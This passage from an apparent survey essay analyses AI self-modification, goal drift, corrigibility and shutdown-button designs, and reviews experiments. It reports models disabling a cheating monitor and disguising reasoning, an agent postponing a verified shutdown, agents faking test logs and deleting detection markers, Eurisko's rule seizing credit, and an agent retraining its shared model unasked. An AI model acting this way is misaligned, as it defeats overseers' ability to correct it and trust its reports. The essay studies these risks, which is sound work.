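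Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can align a successor. Progress would then stall at roughly human-level ability if the decision were up to the AI systems. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code in 2026, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because people still chose most of the goals. An AI system's refusal to improve itself would not necessarily be good for people. Salib suggests that AI systems might also try to stop humans from building better ones, for example by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code.

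An AI may have good reason to improve itself even if it is unsure that the improved version will share its goal. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal as it is, 300 if the improved version shares the goal, and none if it does not. It should improve itself if the chance of a shared goal is above one in three. If the improvement would add only 10%, the chance would have to be above 100/110, or about 91%. Staying as it is may also be worth much less than 100 units, for example if its developers plan to replace it next year with a model whose goals it can't influence.

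Salib's examples treat the successor as a separate party, but Salib explains in a footnote that the argument concerns the content of the goal, not identity. If an AI wants as much bent metal as possible, it makes no difference whether the system doing the bending is still the same AI. It does matter if the AI wants to bend the metal itself, because the successor's work then counts only if the AI regards the successor as itself. Salib thinks such self-referring goals are likely, since training normally rewards a system for what it does. But developers may be able to influence what an AI regards as itself. In Hao and Ho's experiments, training a model to identify with its weights made it less willing to accept their replacement.

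The argument is much stronger against building a new model than against a small edit. Training a model from scratch produces new values, and retraining can shift existing ones. Adding a search tool to the harness leaves the weights unchanged, and the agent can remove the tool if it causes trouble. If such an edit has a 99% chance of preserving the goal and raises results by 10%, its expected value is 0.99 × 110, or about 109, compared with 100 for making no change, so the agent should accept it. An agent that reasons this way may refuse to build a successor but accept one small edit after another. After 100 independent edits, the chance that its goal has survived them all is about 37%.

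### Goals that are allowed to change

Salib assumes that an AI would want to keep the goal it has. Ben Goertzel, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) researcher, thinks that an open-ended intelligence must also be able to grow into forms its earlier versions could not have understood. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that human goals are too ambiguous and changeable for a precise copy of them to work well in a machine. He also argues that making part of the code unchangeable would not help much, because the adaptable parts would work around it or the system would persuade someone to change it.

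Goertzel would instead give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its goals may change. A metagoal for goal stability guides the system towards a state in which its main goals stay nearly the same. A metagoal for moderated goal evolution lets them change only slowly. Goertzel also suggests a hybrid that allows slow change when this seems feasible and returns to stability when too much is uncertain.

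The mathematics of goal stability relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the effect of one round of self-modification and d the distance between two possible states of the system. If there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

for all states x and y, then repeated rounds bring the system ever closer to a single state that F leaves unchanged. With c = 0.8, each round moves the system at most 80% as far as the round before. If the first round moves it by one unit, all the rounds together can move it by at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units.

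However, the theorem also implies that the system approaches the same state wherever it starts. The outcome therefore depends on the process of self-modification, and the makers' initial goal has no effect unless they also build it into that process. Goertzel describes the proofs as rough sketches and offers no absolute guarantees.

Moderated goal evolution limits how fast a system's goals change but not how far they can eventually move. A system whose goals move by one unit a year could be 100 units from its original goals after a century. Slow change would give people time to object, but only if they could measure it and still had the power to stop it. In Goertzel's most flexible version, the measure of change can also evolve, so the system might come to count a large change as a small one.

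Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect a reflecting AI to change its goals, but in ways that are bad for people. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they reject the hope that a smart AI with a flawed goal would work out what its makers had wanted and then correct itself. They argue that an AI can revise its preferences only by using the preferences it already has. Similarly, people who understand evolution do not adopt its standard of reproductive fitness as their own, because nothing they already care about gives them a reason to.

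Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have reason to fix some of its flaws but not others. If it keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments, it has a reason to fix the problem, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, reflection will only confirm that wanting them is a good way to get them, so it won't consider the goal a defect even though people would.

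A mind with several conflicting preferences might change a great deal before it reached what they call a reflective equilibrium, where its core preferences hardly change any more. Small early differences could determine which preferences it kept. They think even good tendencies could disappear. Curiosity, for example, is a rough way of finding useful information, and an AI that was not fond of its curiosity might replace it with a calculation of which information is worth having.

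The case against automatic self-correction is strong, because it follows from the premise that an agent judges changes by its present goal. The prediction that kindness would disappear is less certain, because an AI that was kind and wanted to remain kind would use the same process of reflection to protect its kindness. The outcome depends on what training produces, including how the AI regards its own preferences, which cannot be determined from the argument alone.

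### Language models reasoning about their goals

None of these theories fits language models neatly, because language models have no utility function stored in one place. Their goals are implicit in their weights and depend partly on their instructions, so a model can be wrong about what its goals are. If it steps back from a user's request in the way Lucassen described, it might reach a new view of its goal without deciding to replace that goal. If it saves that view to memory and acts on it in later sessions, it has modified itself.

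Training on long tasks discourages models from abandoning an assigned goal, since doing so usually means failing the task. But once a model stops changing its goal during training, there are no more such failures to penalise, so its tendency to keep the goal may be only just strong enough for the situations that training covered. The same training also rewards models for reinterpreting instructions and revising subgoals, and they could apply these skills to their main goals.

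Reasoning about a goal does not always change it. A person can conclude that thirst is a nuisance and still be thirsty, and a model's habit of following instructions may be just as hard to reason away. But people on hunger strike act against a basic drive for a goal they have adopted, so a strong drive does not always determine behaviour.

A model's stated goal can also change without self-modification. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which agents had an assigned goal, such as minimising the emissions of an investment portfolio, and then spent a long period pursuing a competing goal, such as profit. The longer this period lasted, the further their stated goals moved from the assigned one. When switching goals was the only pressure, agents whose stated goal had drifted nearly always stated a mixture of the two goals. A new session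 would normally remove this drift, but an agent that wrote notes about its purpose before then could make the drift permanent.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft new versions, test them in conversations, and adopt one or stop. In all 54 runs, the model adopted at least one new prompt, even when it had no assigned goal and could stop immediately. Honesty, clarity and curiosity were common values in all six models' prompts and remained stable, even in a GPT-4o run with 101 versions.

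This shows that a model can rewrite its instructions many times without dropping its stated values. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the weights never changed. Many of the edits may also have had little effect. In a blind test of 20 of GPT-4o's attempts to improve itself, GPT-4o judged the answers and never consistently preferred those from the old prompt or the new one.

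Some runs changed the prompt's purpose. When Stroganov told the models to make themselves happier, 8 of the 18 final prompts no longer described a user to help. When the models had no assigned goal, all 18 still described one. The models were following an instruction, so this isn't spontaneous drift. But it shows that a list of stated values may not reveal an important change, because an agent can go on valuing honesty and curiosity after it stops trying to help anyone.

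*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested whether a short value statement changes what a coding agent builds and how well it performs. The agents spent 15 sessions improving a program, with the statement in their instructions. In the main experiments, the researchers restored the statement's original wording before every session. One statement, based on openness to change, encouraged bold changes, while another was based on the opposite value, conservation. On a geometry problem from a programming contest, every run with the openness statement scored higher than every run with the conservation statement.

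In a follow-up experiment on the same problem, the agents could revise their own values, and the spread of scores between the groups shrank to roughly a third. The openness group did worse than before and the conservation group did better. Most of the revised value statements became specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

These agents may have kept their goal, since the task and scoring stayed the same and the values were partly a means to a better score. But the openness group's revisions lowered its scores, so those agents failed to predict which changes would serve even a fixed goal. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. That oversight matters even more if designers want a value for its own sake. For example, an agent told to be cautious might edit out the caution because it seems to slow its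 work.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would defend its goal. Studies of self-preservation come closer, because an agent that is shut down can no longer pursue its goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two such studies and finds weak evidence of self-preservation in both. One tested 16 major models in simulated crises where a harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Both studies explicitly stressed the goal, and neither tested subtler methods, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

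## Whether a self-repairing agent would undo human correction

An agent can undo a correction without trying to defend its goal. Suppose a shop uses an agent with a refund tool to answer customers' messages. The operator finds that the agent gives refunds to people who aren't entitled to them, so she deletes the tool from the harness. The agent later compares its harness with a saved copy, finds the tool missing, restores it and starts issuing refunds again.

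The general argument has three premises:

1. A self-repairing agent restores its reference state after a disturbance.
2. Human correction moves the agent away from that state.
3. The agent cannot tell correction from damage.

If all three are true, the agent will reverse the correction, and a more capable repairer will reverse it sooner.

### When the premises hold

The first premise holds only for parts that the agent monitors and can change. If the operator also cancels the agent's password for the payment system, the agent can restore the tool, but the tool won't work. The outcome also depends on what the agent measures. An agent that checks a list of its parts will restore the deleted tool, while one that checks its results may notice that it now resolves 70% of complaints instead of 90% and start sending gift vouchers of the same value, which the operator may find harder to spot than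 a restored file. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) relates this problem to persistence. An agent that gives up at every setback is useless for long projects, but an extremely persistent one resists correction.

The second premise fails if the operator changes the reference state too. If she deletes the tool from both the harness and the saved copy, the agent has nothing to restore. But she has to find every trace of it, because a test may still check for the tool, or the agent's memory may still contain a note recommending it for late parcels. As with the outdated four-hour rule for urgent tickets, one forgotten test can make the agent treat a deliberate change as a fault.

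The third premise is true of an agent that only compares files, because a disk error could have removed the tool in the same way. A language-model agent can also use other evidence, such as a message from the operator explaining her decision. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something it picked up on a walk but prefers to drop it once its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may generally prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop when someone asks. The request is also evidence that continuing could do harm. This is a good reply if the request reaches the part of the agent that makes repairs, but a nightly program that only compares files never reads the operator's message.

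### Counting authorised changes as healthy

The main reply to the argument defines the reference state as the last saved state plus every authorised change since then. The harness without the refund tool then counts as healthy. Self-repair would protect the correction, because if someone restored an old backup by mistake, the agent would remove the tool again. For this to work, the agent must recognise authorised changes, keep an accurate record of them and have no reason to misread them.

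Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested how seven models respond to an authorised instruction to stop, which they inserted into records of unfinished coding work. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or have a separate program check the instruction's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

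The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures. In another test, they hid stop instructions in files and data that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The correct response was to continue the task.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
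| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, most models either ignored many genuine instructions or obeyed many false ones. Signatures helped a great deal, but some models confirmed that an instruction was genuine and still didn't follow it. Such cases made up 60.8% of the failures in the developer sessions, though less than 1% of all responses there. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. These models were not repairing themselves, but a self-repairing agent would also need to identify genuine instructions and give them priority over unfinished work.

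A signature also doesn't determine who should be able to sign. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, refers to "authorized parties", and Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, to "designated channels", but both take these as given in their mathematics. Hudson warns that whoever controls the channels could redirect an agent from a broadly beneficial goal to a private one, and suggests that regulation or oversight bodies could help decide who may make which changes.

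Repair can also damage the record of authorised changes. Suppose the operator deletes the refund tool on Tuesday and logs the change, and on Wednesday the agent recovers from a crash by restoring Monday's backup. The agent now has the tool again. If the backup included the log, the record of the removal is gone too, so the agent will pass every later check. The log should therefore be kept where the agent cannot edit or restore it, and after each recovery the agent should reapply any logged changes made since the backup. An authorised change can also undermine this arrangement. Holtman points out that the risk is greatest when a change can alter the agent's willingness to accept further changes.

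Finally, a goal-directed agent may have a reason to define authorised changes narrowly. Suppose its goal is to resolve complaints, refunds raise its success rate from 70% to 90%, and the operator has banned the refund tool. The agent would then benefit from any interpretation of the ban that still permits refunds. It might decide that the ban doesn't cover vouchers, or that it was meant to last a day. Thorstad notes that an agent can have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes may outweigh the gain from evading them. But designers would have to ensure that the agent has this respect and that it outweighs the gain.

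In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) doubt that penalties for deception or for blocking a shutdown button would solve this problem. An agent that still wants to avoid correction would have a reason to look for ways to resist that the penalties don't cover. They consider it a mistake to build an agent that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They want designs that give the agent no reason to resist.

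### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and, when it modifies itself or builds other agents, preserves people's ability to correct it. They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal unless someone presses the button, in which case it should shut down. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and any successors it builds should also obey the button. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should want to preserve such a switch even if it can modify itself.

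The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility function, U_N, if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a function that rewards shutting down, U_S, if somebody does. It is hard to decide how much shutting down should be worth. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutdown after a press is worth c, and the chance of a press is 50%. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 5 + 0.5c. Blocking the button reduces its utility from normal work by 1, to 9, so it will do that if c is below 8. If the agent presses the button, it gets c, so it will do that if c is above 10.

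A value of 9 avoids both problems only while the other numbers stay the same. If the agent's work becomes worth 30, the agent expects 19.5 from leaving the button alone and 29 from blocking it.

Utility indifference, a method developed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the balance for each action a. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

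The agent now expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won give up no utility to change the chance of a press. But it also won't give up any to keep the button effective. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy construction machines. If making the machines obey the button takes slightly more work, the agent will leave that feature out, because f makes up for the utility it would lose in a poor shutdown. If a fault broke the code that reads the button, a self-repairing agent of this kind would have no reason to spend even a second fixing it.

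The method can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected utility without a press is then 10, and f gives the agent the same amount after a press. The agent now expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

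### Later designs

Holtman studied an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. An electric car earns 1 before and after the press. The agent can build nine petrol cars per period instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby people to delay the press. In simulations, it did so whenever lobbying had any effect. At one level of lobbying power, raising the reward for electric cars after the press to 2 removed the incentive to lobby, but raising it to 2.5 made the agent lobby for an earlier press.

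Holtman adds a safety layer that calculates the right balance when the shutdown button is pressed. Holtman proves that an agent with this layer meets all five shutdown requirements in a large set of "non-hostile universes", and that it has a reason to protect the layer's key elements. This fixes the earlier design's failure to preserve shutdown. But Holtman also reports a later example of an agent that satisfies every requirement and is still less corrigible than people would want.

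Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates. It then rewards the agent for each action as if it had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown, and going by way of a button that disables shutdown requests is worth 8. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, the highest of the four combinations of route and response. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, so being shut down afterwards does not reduce its reward.

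Hudson tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the instructions told the models to pass the tests and explained how to disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the instructions gave them the modified goal, they did so only 1.0% of the time. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, but they tried to disguise their reasoning only 0.1% of the time, down from 17.3%.

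This method discourages costly ways of preventing updates, but Hudson notes that it does not strictly discourage free ones. This matters for self-repair because erasing a correction adds no cost if the shop's agent already restores its files every night. Hudson therefore recommends making updates at least slightly costly to disrupt. Extending the method to successors also requires a list of the actions that would create an incorrigible agent, and that list is hard to write.

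In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five utility functions, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. No gain on the task can outweigh a loss on the others, and any agents it creates inherit all five. The shop's agent would have to ask before restoring the refund tool.

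However, Nayebi's multi-step guarantee applies only to very short-sighted agents. It requires the smallest safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights on the five functions, where γ is the discount factor. That margin is at most the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so it would have little reason to plan ahead.

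The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs, which would remove one reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that this lowers performance. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five, but an agent trained this way chooses at random whether to extend it, however many coins are available. Self-repair could suffer in the same way, because agents often repair themselves so that they can work for longer.

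### How an agent can become hard to teach

An agent may accept every correction but learn less and less from each one. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent teachable if it can still learn from new human information after any self-modification it is allowed to make. They divide the learner into five components and argue that changes to any of them could weaken correction.

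| Component | What it determines | Example in the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space (H) | What the agent can represent | It no longer distinguishes customers who are owed a refund from those who would like one |
| Update rule (A) | How strongly new evidence changes it | It gives customer ratings more weight than the operator's corrections |
| Meta-decision layer (M) | Which self-modifications it accepts | It rejects any change that lowers its score |
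| Internal state (S) | What it remembers | It deletes old corrections to save space |
| Reward interface (R) | What it counts as success | It counts every closed complaint as a success |

Wang and colleagues use the term "structural incorrigibility" for an agent that has no motive to resist correction but has become hard to correct because of changes like these. Suppose the agent edits its update rule 20 times, and each edit cuts the weight on human correction by 10% because this slightly raises customer ratings. The weight falls to 12% of its original value (0.9²⁰), so a lesson that once took ten examples now takes about 80. The agent never refused a correction, and its ordinary work may look as good as before.

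An acceptance rule designed to keep out bad changes can have a similar effect. If stopping improper refunds lowers the agent's score, the rule will reject the operator's correction just as it would a bug. The agent may also learn a correction too narrowly, one of the risks the same authors' cap on capacity is meant to limit. After the operator reverses five refunds, a very flexible learner could memorise those five customers and keep refunding others like them.

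Neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn even without self-modification. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on one task after another gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they learned no better than a shallow network. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which affects tasks the network has already learned.

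Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested small language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. Larger models began to decline later. The two smallest learned Vietnamese less well right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. The largest model at first improved by more than 1.5%, but eventually declined too.

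*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less serious when tasks change gradually, as they often do in practice. However, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found some loss when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training. An agent that edits only its harness avoids this problem because its weights don't change, but its memory and acceptance rule can still make it harder to correct.

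Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small experiment on artificial data. They trained two versions of a classifier on the same task, stopping one at a set training budget and continuing the other to 2.4 times that budget. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%, or 36.9% and 37.0% on data from a shifted source. But the gap between test loss and training loss (loss is a measure of error) grew from 0.030 to 0.058. The researchers then gave both versions the same corrective training and tested them on unseen corrections. The version that had stopped earlier gained 0.0050 and the other gained 0.0044, about 12% less. The gain per unit of change in the parameters was 23% lower.

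These results are weak because the two gains differ by only 0.0006, while each has a reported margin of more than 0.003. Neither classifier modified itself, since the researchers decided how long each would train. Training for too long is also a familiar cause of a wider gap between training and test loss. The experiment illustrates how accuracy can hide a change in how well a system learns, but it can't show that self-modifying agents become hard to correct. Wang and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by giving an agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. An operator could run this test on copies of the agent from before and after each self-modification.

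### Goals that grow back

An agent might also accept the deletion of a goal and later recreate it. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel says an agent possesses a goal if its reasoning, memory and self-repair would rebuild an equivalent one after deletion, and the rebuilt goal would again control its behaviour. A goal that is just a sentence in a prompt is gone once the sentence is deleted. He compares possessing a goal to a person's honesty, which is part of their habits, memories and relationships rather than a sentence stored in their head.

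Goertzel proposes measuring how far an agent is from securely possessing its goal. This distance should keep shrinking during normal operation and grow only in proportion to any damage. Researchers could delete a goal's statement or its supporting memories in a copy of the agent and measure how quickly the goal returns. Goertzel uses "regenerative depth" to mean the amount of damage an agent can recover from. He has worked out the theory, but the experiments have not yet been done.

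The theory requires both a "gate" that checks deliberate changes and a "weave" of memories and connections that lets the goal grow back. A gate alone cannot stop gradual forgetting, and a weave alone can fail after one very large approved change. With both, total drift stays limited if repair between changes removes more drift than the next change and any damage add. For example, if repair halves the drift each time and every round adds 3 units, the drift goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and never exceeds 6.

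The same process that restores a goal after tampering or forgetting would also undo an operator's correction. Suppose the shop's agent has the goal of pleasing every customer at any cost to the shop, and the operator moves it 8 units towards a better goal. If each round of repair halves the agent's distance from its original goal, only half a unit of the correction is left after four rounds. The calculation is the same whether the original goal was good or bad.

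A reader commenting on Goertzel's post objected that the agent could treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal, because the measure tracks how far the agent has moved from its goal but not whether the move was justified. The gate doesn't solve this, because it compares the size of a change with the agent's capacity for repair. Goertzel also wants the gate to block changes while the agent is still recovering from damage, which may be when people most need to correct it.

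Goertzel's scheme allows supervised changes of goal, so an operator could replace a bad goal along with the memories and connections that support it, and the agent's repairs would then protect the new goal. Measuring regenerative depth first would help her judge how much to replace. She would also need to stop repairs while she worked. Goertzel warns that an attacker could destroy a goal by depriving its repair process of computing resources, and recommends guaranteeing a minimum supply. If the operator controls that supply, she can pause repair until she has finished the correction, but if the agent controls it, the old goal may begin to grow back before then.

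## Harmful self-modifications seen in experiments

AI systems have changed themselves in harmful ways since the early 1980s. The best-known early case is Lenat's program Eurisko.

### A rule that took credit for other rules' work

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program that tried to make discoveries by itself. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover new heuristics, the rules of thumb that suggest which ideas to try. Eurisko could invent heuristics as well as use them. One of its projects was to design fleets for Traveller, a game of space battles.

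Every concept in Eurisko, whether a weapon or a heuristic, had a number called its worth, which could rise to 1,000. In Traveller, the energy gun's worth began at 500 but eventually fell to 100, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. Each concept also recorded its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but as Eurisko played, it was increasingly the heuristic that had produced the concept.

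One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached nearly the highest possible worth, although it had discovered nothing valuable. Whenever another heuristic made a good discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

A heuristic's worth was supposed to reflect how useful it was, but H59's worth reflected only how often its name appeared beside good discoveries. These two measures match as long as no heuristic can edit the credits for discoveries. H59 could edit them, and it didn't have to understand the scoring or aim for a high score to do so. A program that keeps trying new heuristics may sooner or later produce one that writes to the credits, and its high worth then protects it from being discarded.

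### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case four decades later. Its agents sometimes claimed to have used tools when they had not. One wrote a fake log of its code passing unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's parts) that it had never run. The log became part of the model's input, so the agent later treated it as evidence that its changes were sound.

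The researchers asked the system to fix this problem. They added special markers to tool use, wrote a scoring function that relied on the markers to detect invented tool use, and told the system to improve its score. They explicitly told it not to remove the markers. Many of the resulting versions addressed the problem. Others removed the markers, and one of these got a perfect score because the function could no longer detect invented tool use.

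The researchers could not detect the trick from the score. Sakana AI explains that they found it because the archive keeps a traceable record of every change. They concluded that this case was easy to detect, but that preventing such attempts needs more work. They still consider self-improvement a possible way to make agents safer, since some of the fixes were real.

The researchers detected the deletion easily, partly because they were already studying false reports and knew what the markers were for. In a run with thousands of edits, a deleted marker would be harder to detect because it might look like routine cleanup. It may have been cleanup in this case too, since the result doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the test.

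### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

In September 2026, the security company Irregular described a harmful change that involved no trick. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports experiments in which separate instances of one open-weights model, stored on the operator's own machines, ran a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into kelp, a database language Irregular had invented for the experiment, and started with a score of 0% on test requests.

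The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. They did not mention training or replacing a model. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to the weights and training tools and could deploy a new model. It identified the model it shared with the application as the source of the errors, retrained it and deployed the result. The application and all future instances of the agent then ran on the new model.

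Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Irregular also demonstrated two side effects of such updates. A retrained model could memorize sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source, so restricting access to a file of customer records would not be enough to protect them once a model had trained on them. In another experiment, the retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, including any whose users had never reported a problem.

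The agent's diagnosis was reasonable, because the model lacked knowledge of kelp. Retraining was also defensible by the test of whether a fault lies in the agent and will recur. But other services relied on the same model, so replacing it could affect them too, just as an office agent that retrains its own model may also change the company's mail filter. Irregular notes that training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. A careful employee with the same access would probably have asked before replacing a shared model.

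### Safety losses in the model, memory, tools and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined how an agent's ordinary improvements affect safety, which the experiments with Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not test. They studied changes to four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps in its work). They call self-modification that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

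| Part changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% |
| Memory of coding strategies | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory of past cases | Actions against the interests of users or the business | 0% | 71.8% |
| Tools | Unsafe results when reusing a tool | No comparison | 65.5% |
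| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The model result comes from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks, solves them and learns from the results. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested was less safe after this training, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. They repeated the training for 200 steps, testing the model every ten, and found that safety declined gradually. The figures in the table are for one model with seven billion parameters. Safety training afterwards raised its rate of safe answers to 62.75%, still below its rate before the Absolute-Zero training.

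Another agent, which operates a computer through its screen, trained on tasks created from its own recent failures. After this training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

In the first memory experiment, a coding agent worked on software bugs for three rounds and summarised useful strategies, while its weights stayed the same. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without the strategies, it refused 159 and fully complied with one. With the strategies, it refused 87 and fully complied with 33, while the other 40 answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The researchers compared the strategies with no memory at all, so it's unclear whether the advice in them weakened the refusals or any long passage about coding would have done so.

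The second memory experiment covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned, and gave them to seven models. In one case, the history favoured reassuring patients, and the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models never acted this badly without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, this test shows how models use a misleading memory rather than how often they acquire one.

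In a smaller test, the memory built up over 100 simulated customer conversations. The agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By the 60th conversation it had adopted the rule that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety had collapsed. Each stage had only ten test questions, so the size of the collapse is uncertain, but the logs support this explanation.

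Shao and colleagues tested tool-making by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent wrote a tool for unpacking an archive file, then used it on an archive that might contain a path leading outside the intended folder. On average, 34.5% of the second tasks went wrong because the tool was insecure, and another 31% because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. These figures may largely reflect how often the models write insecure code anyway. Saving an insecure tool adds to the harm mainly by repeating the mistake in later tasks.

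The agents were also poor at judging whether other people's tools were safe. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, then asked the agents to turn them into tools. GPT-4o refused one sample, and the best model refused 27 (7%). When told to check for safety first, the best model refused 69%, so much of the failure came from not checking.

The workflow result has an especially simple explanation. A search program tried 20 rounds of changes to find the arrangement that wrote the best code. It settled on making three separate attempts and having a model combine or choose among them, a common and harmless-looking design. But the last step could prefer a detailed answer to a cautious one. If each attempt refused 36.3% of harmful requests independently, and any answer beat a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did:

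0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

The measured rate was 5.6%. This match is partly luck, because three attempts by one model are unlikely to be fully independent. Still, the calculation shows how a sensible way of choosing code can remove most refusals without making any single attempt less safe.

### Newer comparisons

*Your Agent May Misevolve* used models from 2025 and earlier. *SEABench* (2026) compares self-modifying agents with unmodified ones across three base models and three parts of the agent. The self-modifying agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), while the unmodified ones had 833 in as many attempts (24%). The self-modifying agents also completed more of their later tasks in all but one combination of model and part, so an operator who watched only task completion would usually have approved the changes.

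The benchmark's developers warn that these cases may not be representative, because the process that produced them searches for histories in which self-modification leads to failures. Suppose, for example, that self-modification makes 5% of agents less safe and another 5% safer, with no effect on average. If researchers examine 1,000 agents and keep only the 50 that got worse, every agent they keep will show a decline. The difference between 24% and 32% is therefore good evidence that self-modification can cause failures, but poor evidence of how often it does.

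*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines how an agent that succeeds by unsafe means may save its method as a reusable skill, which can lead to more failures. For example, if the agent finishes a job by skipping a permission check and stores the steps, it can skip the check in every later job of that kind.

### Three causes of harm

In some of these cases, the agent gamed its evaluator, raising its score without making the improvement the score was supposed to measure. In others, the improvement was real but had a side effect that nobody measured. Irregular's agent made a change that nobody had authorised.

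| Case | Main cause | Could a simple optimiser cause it? |
|---|---|---|
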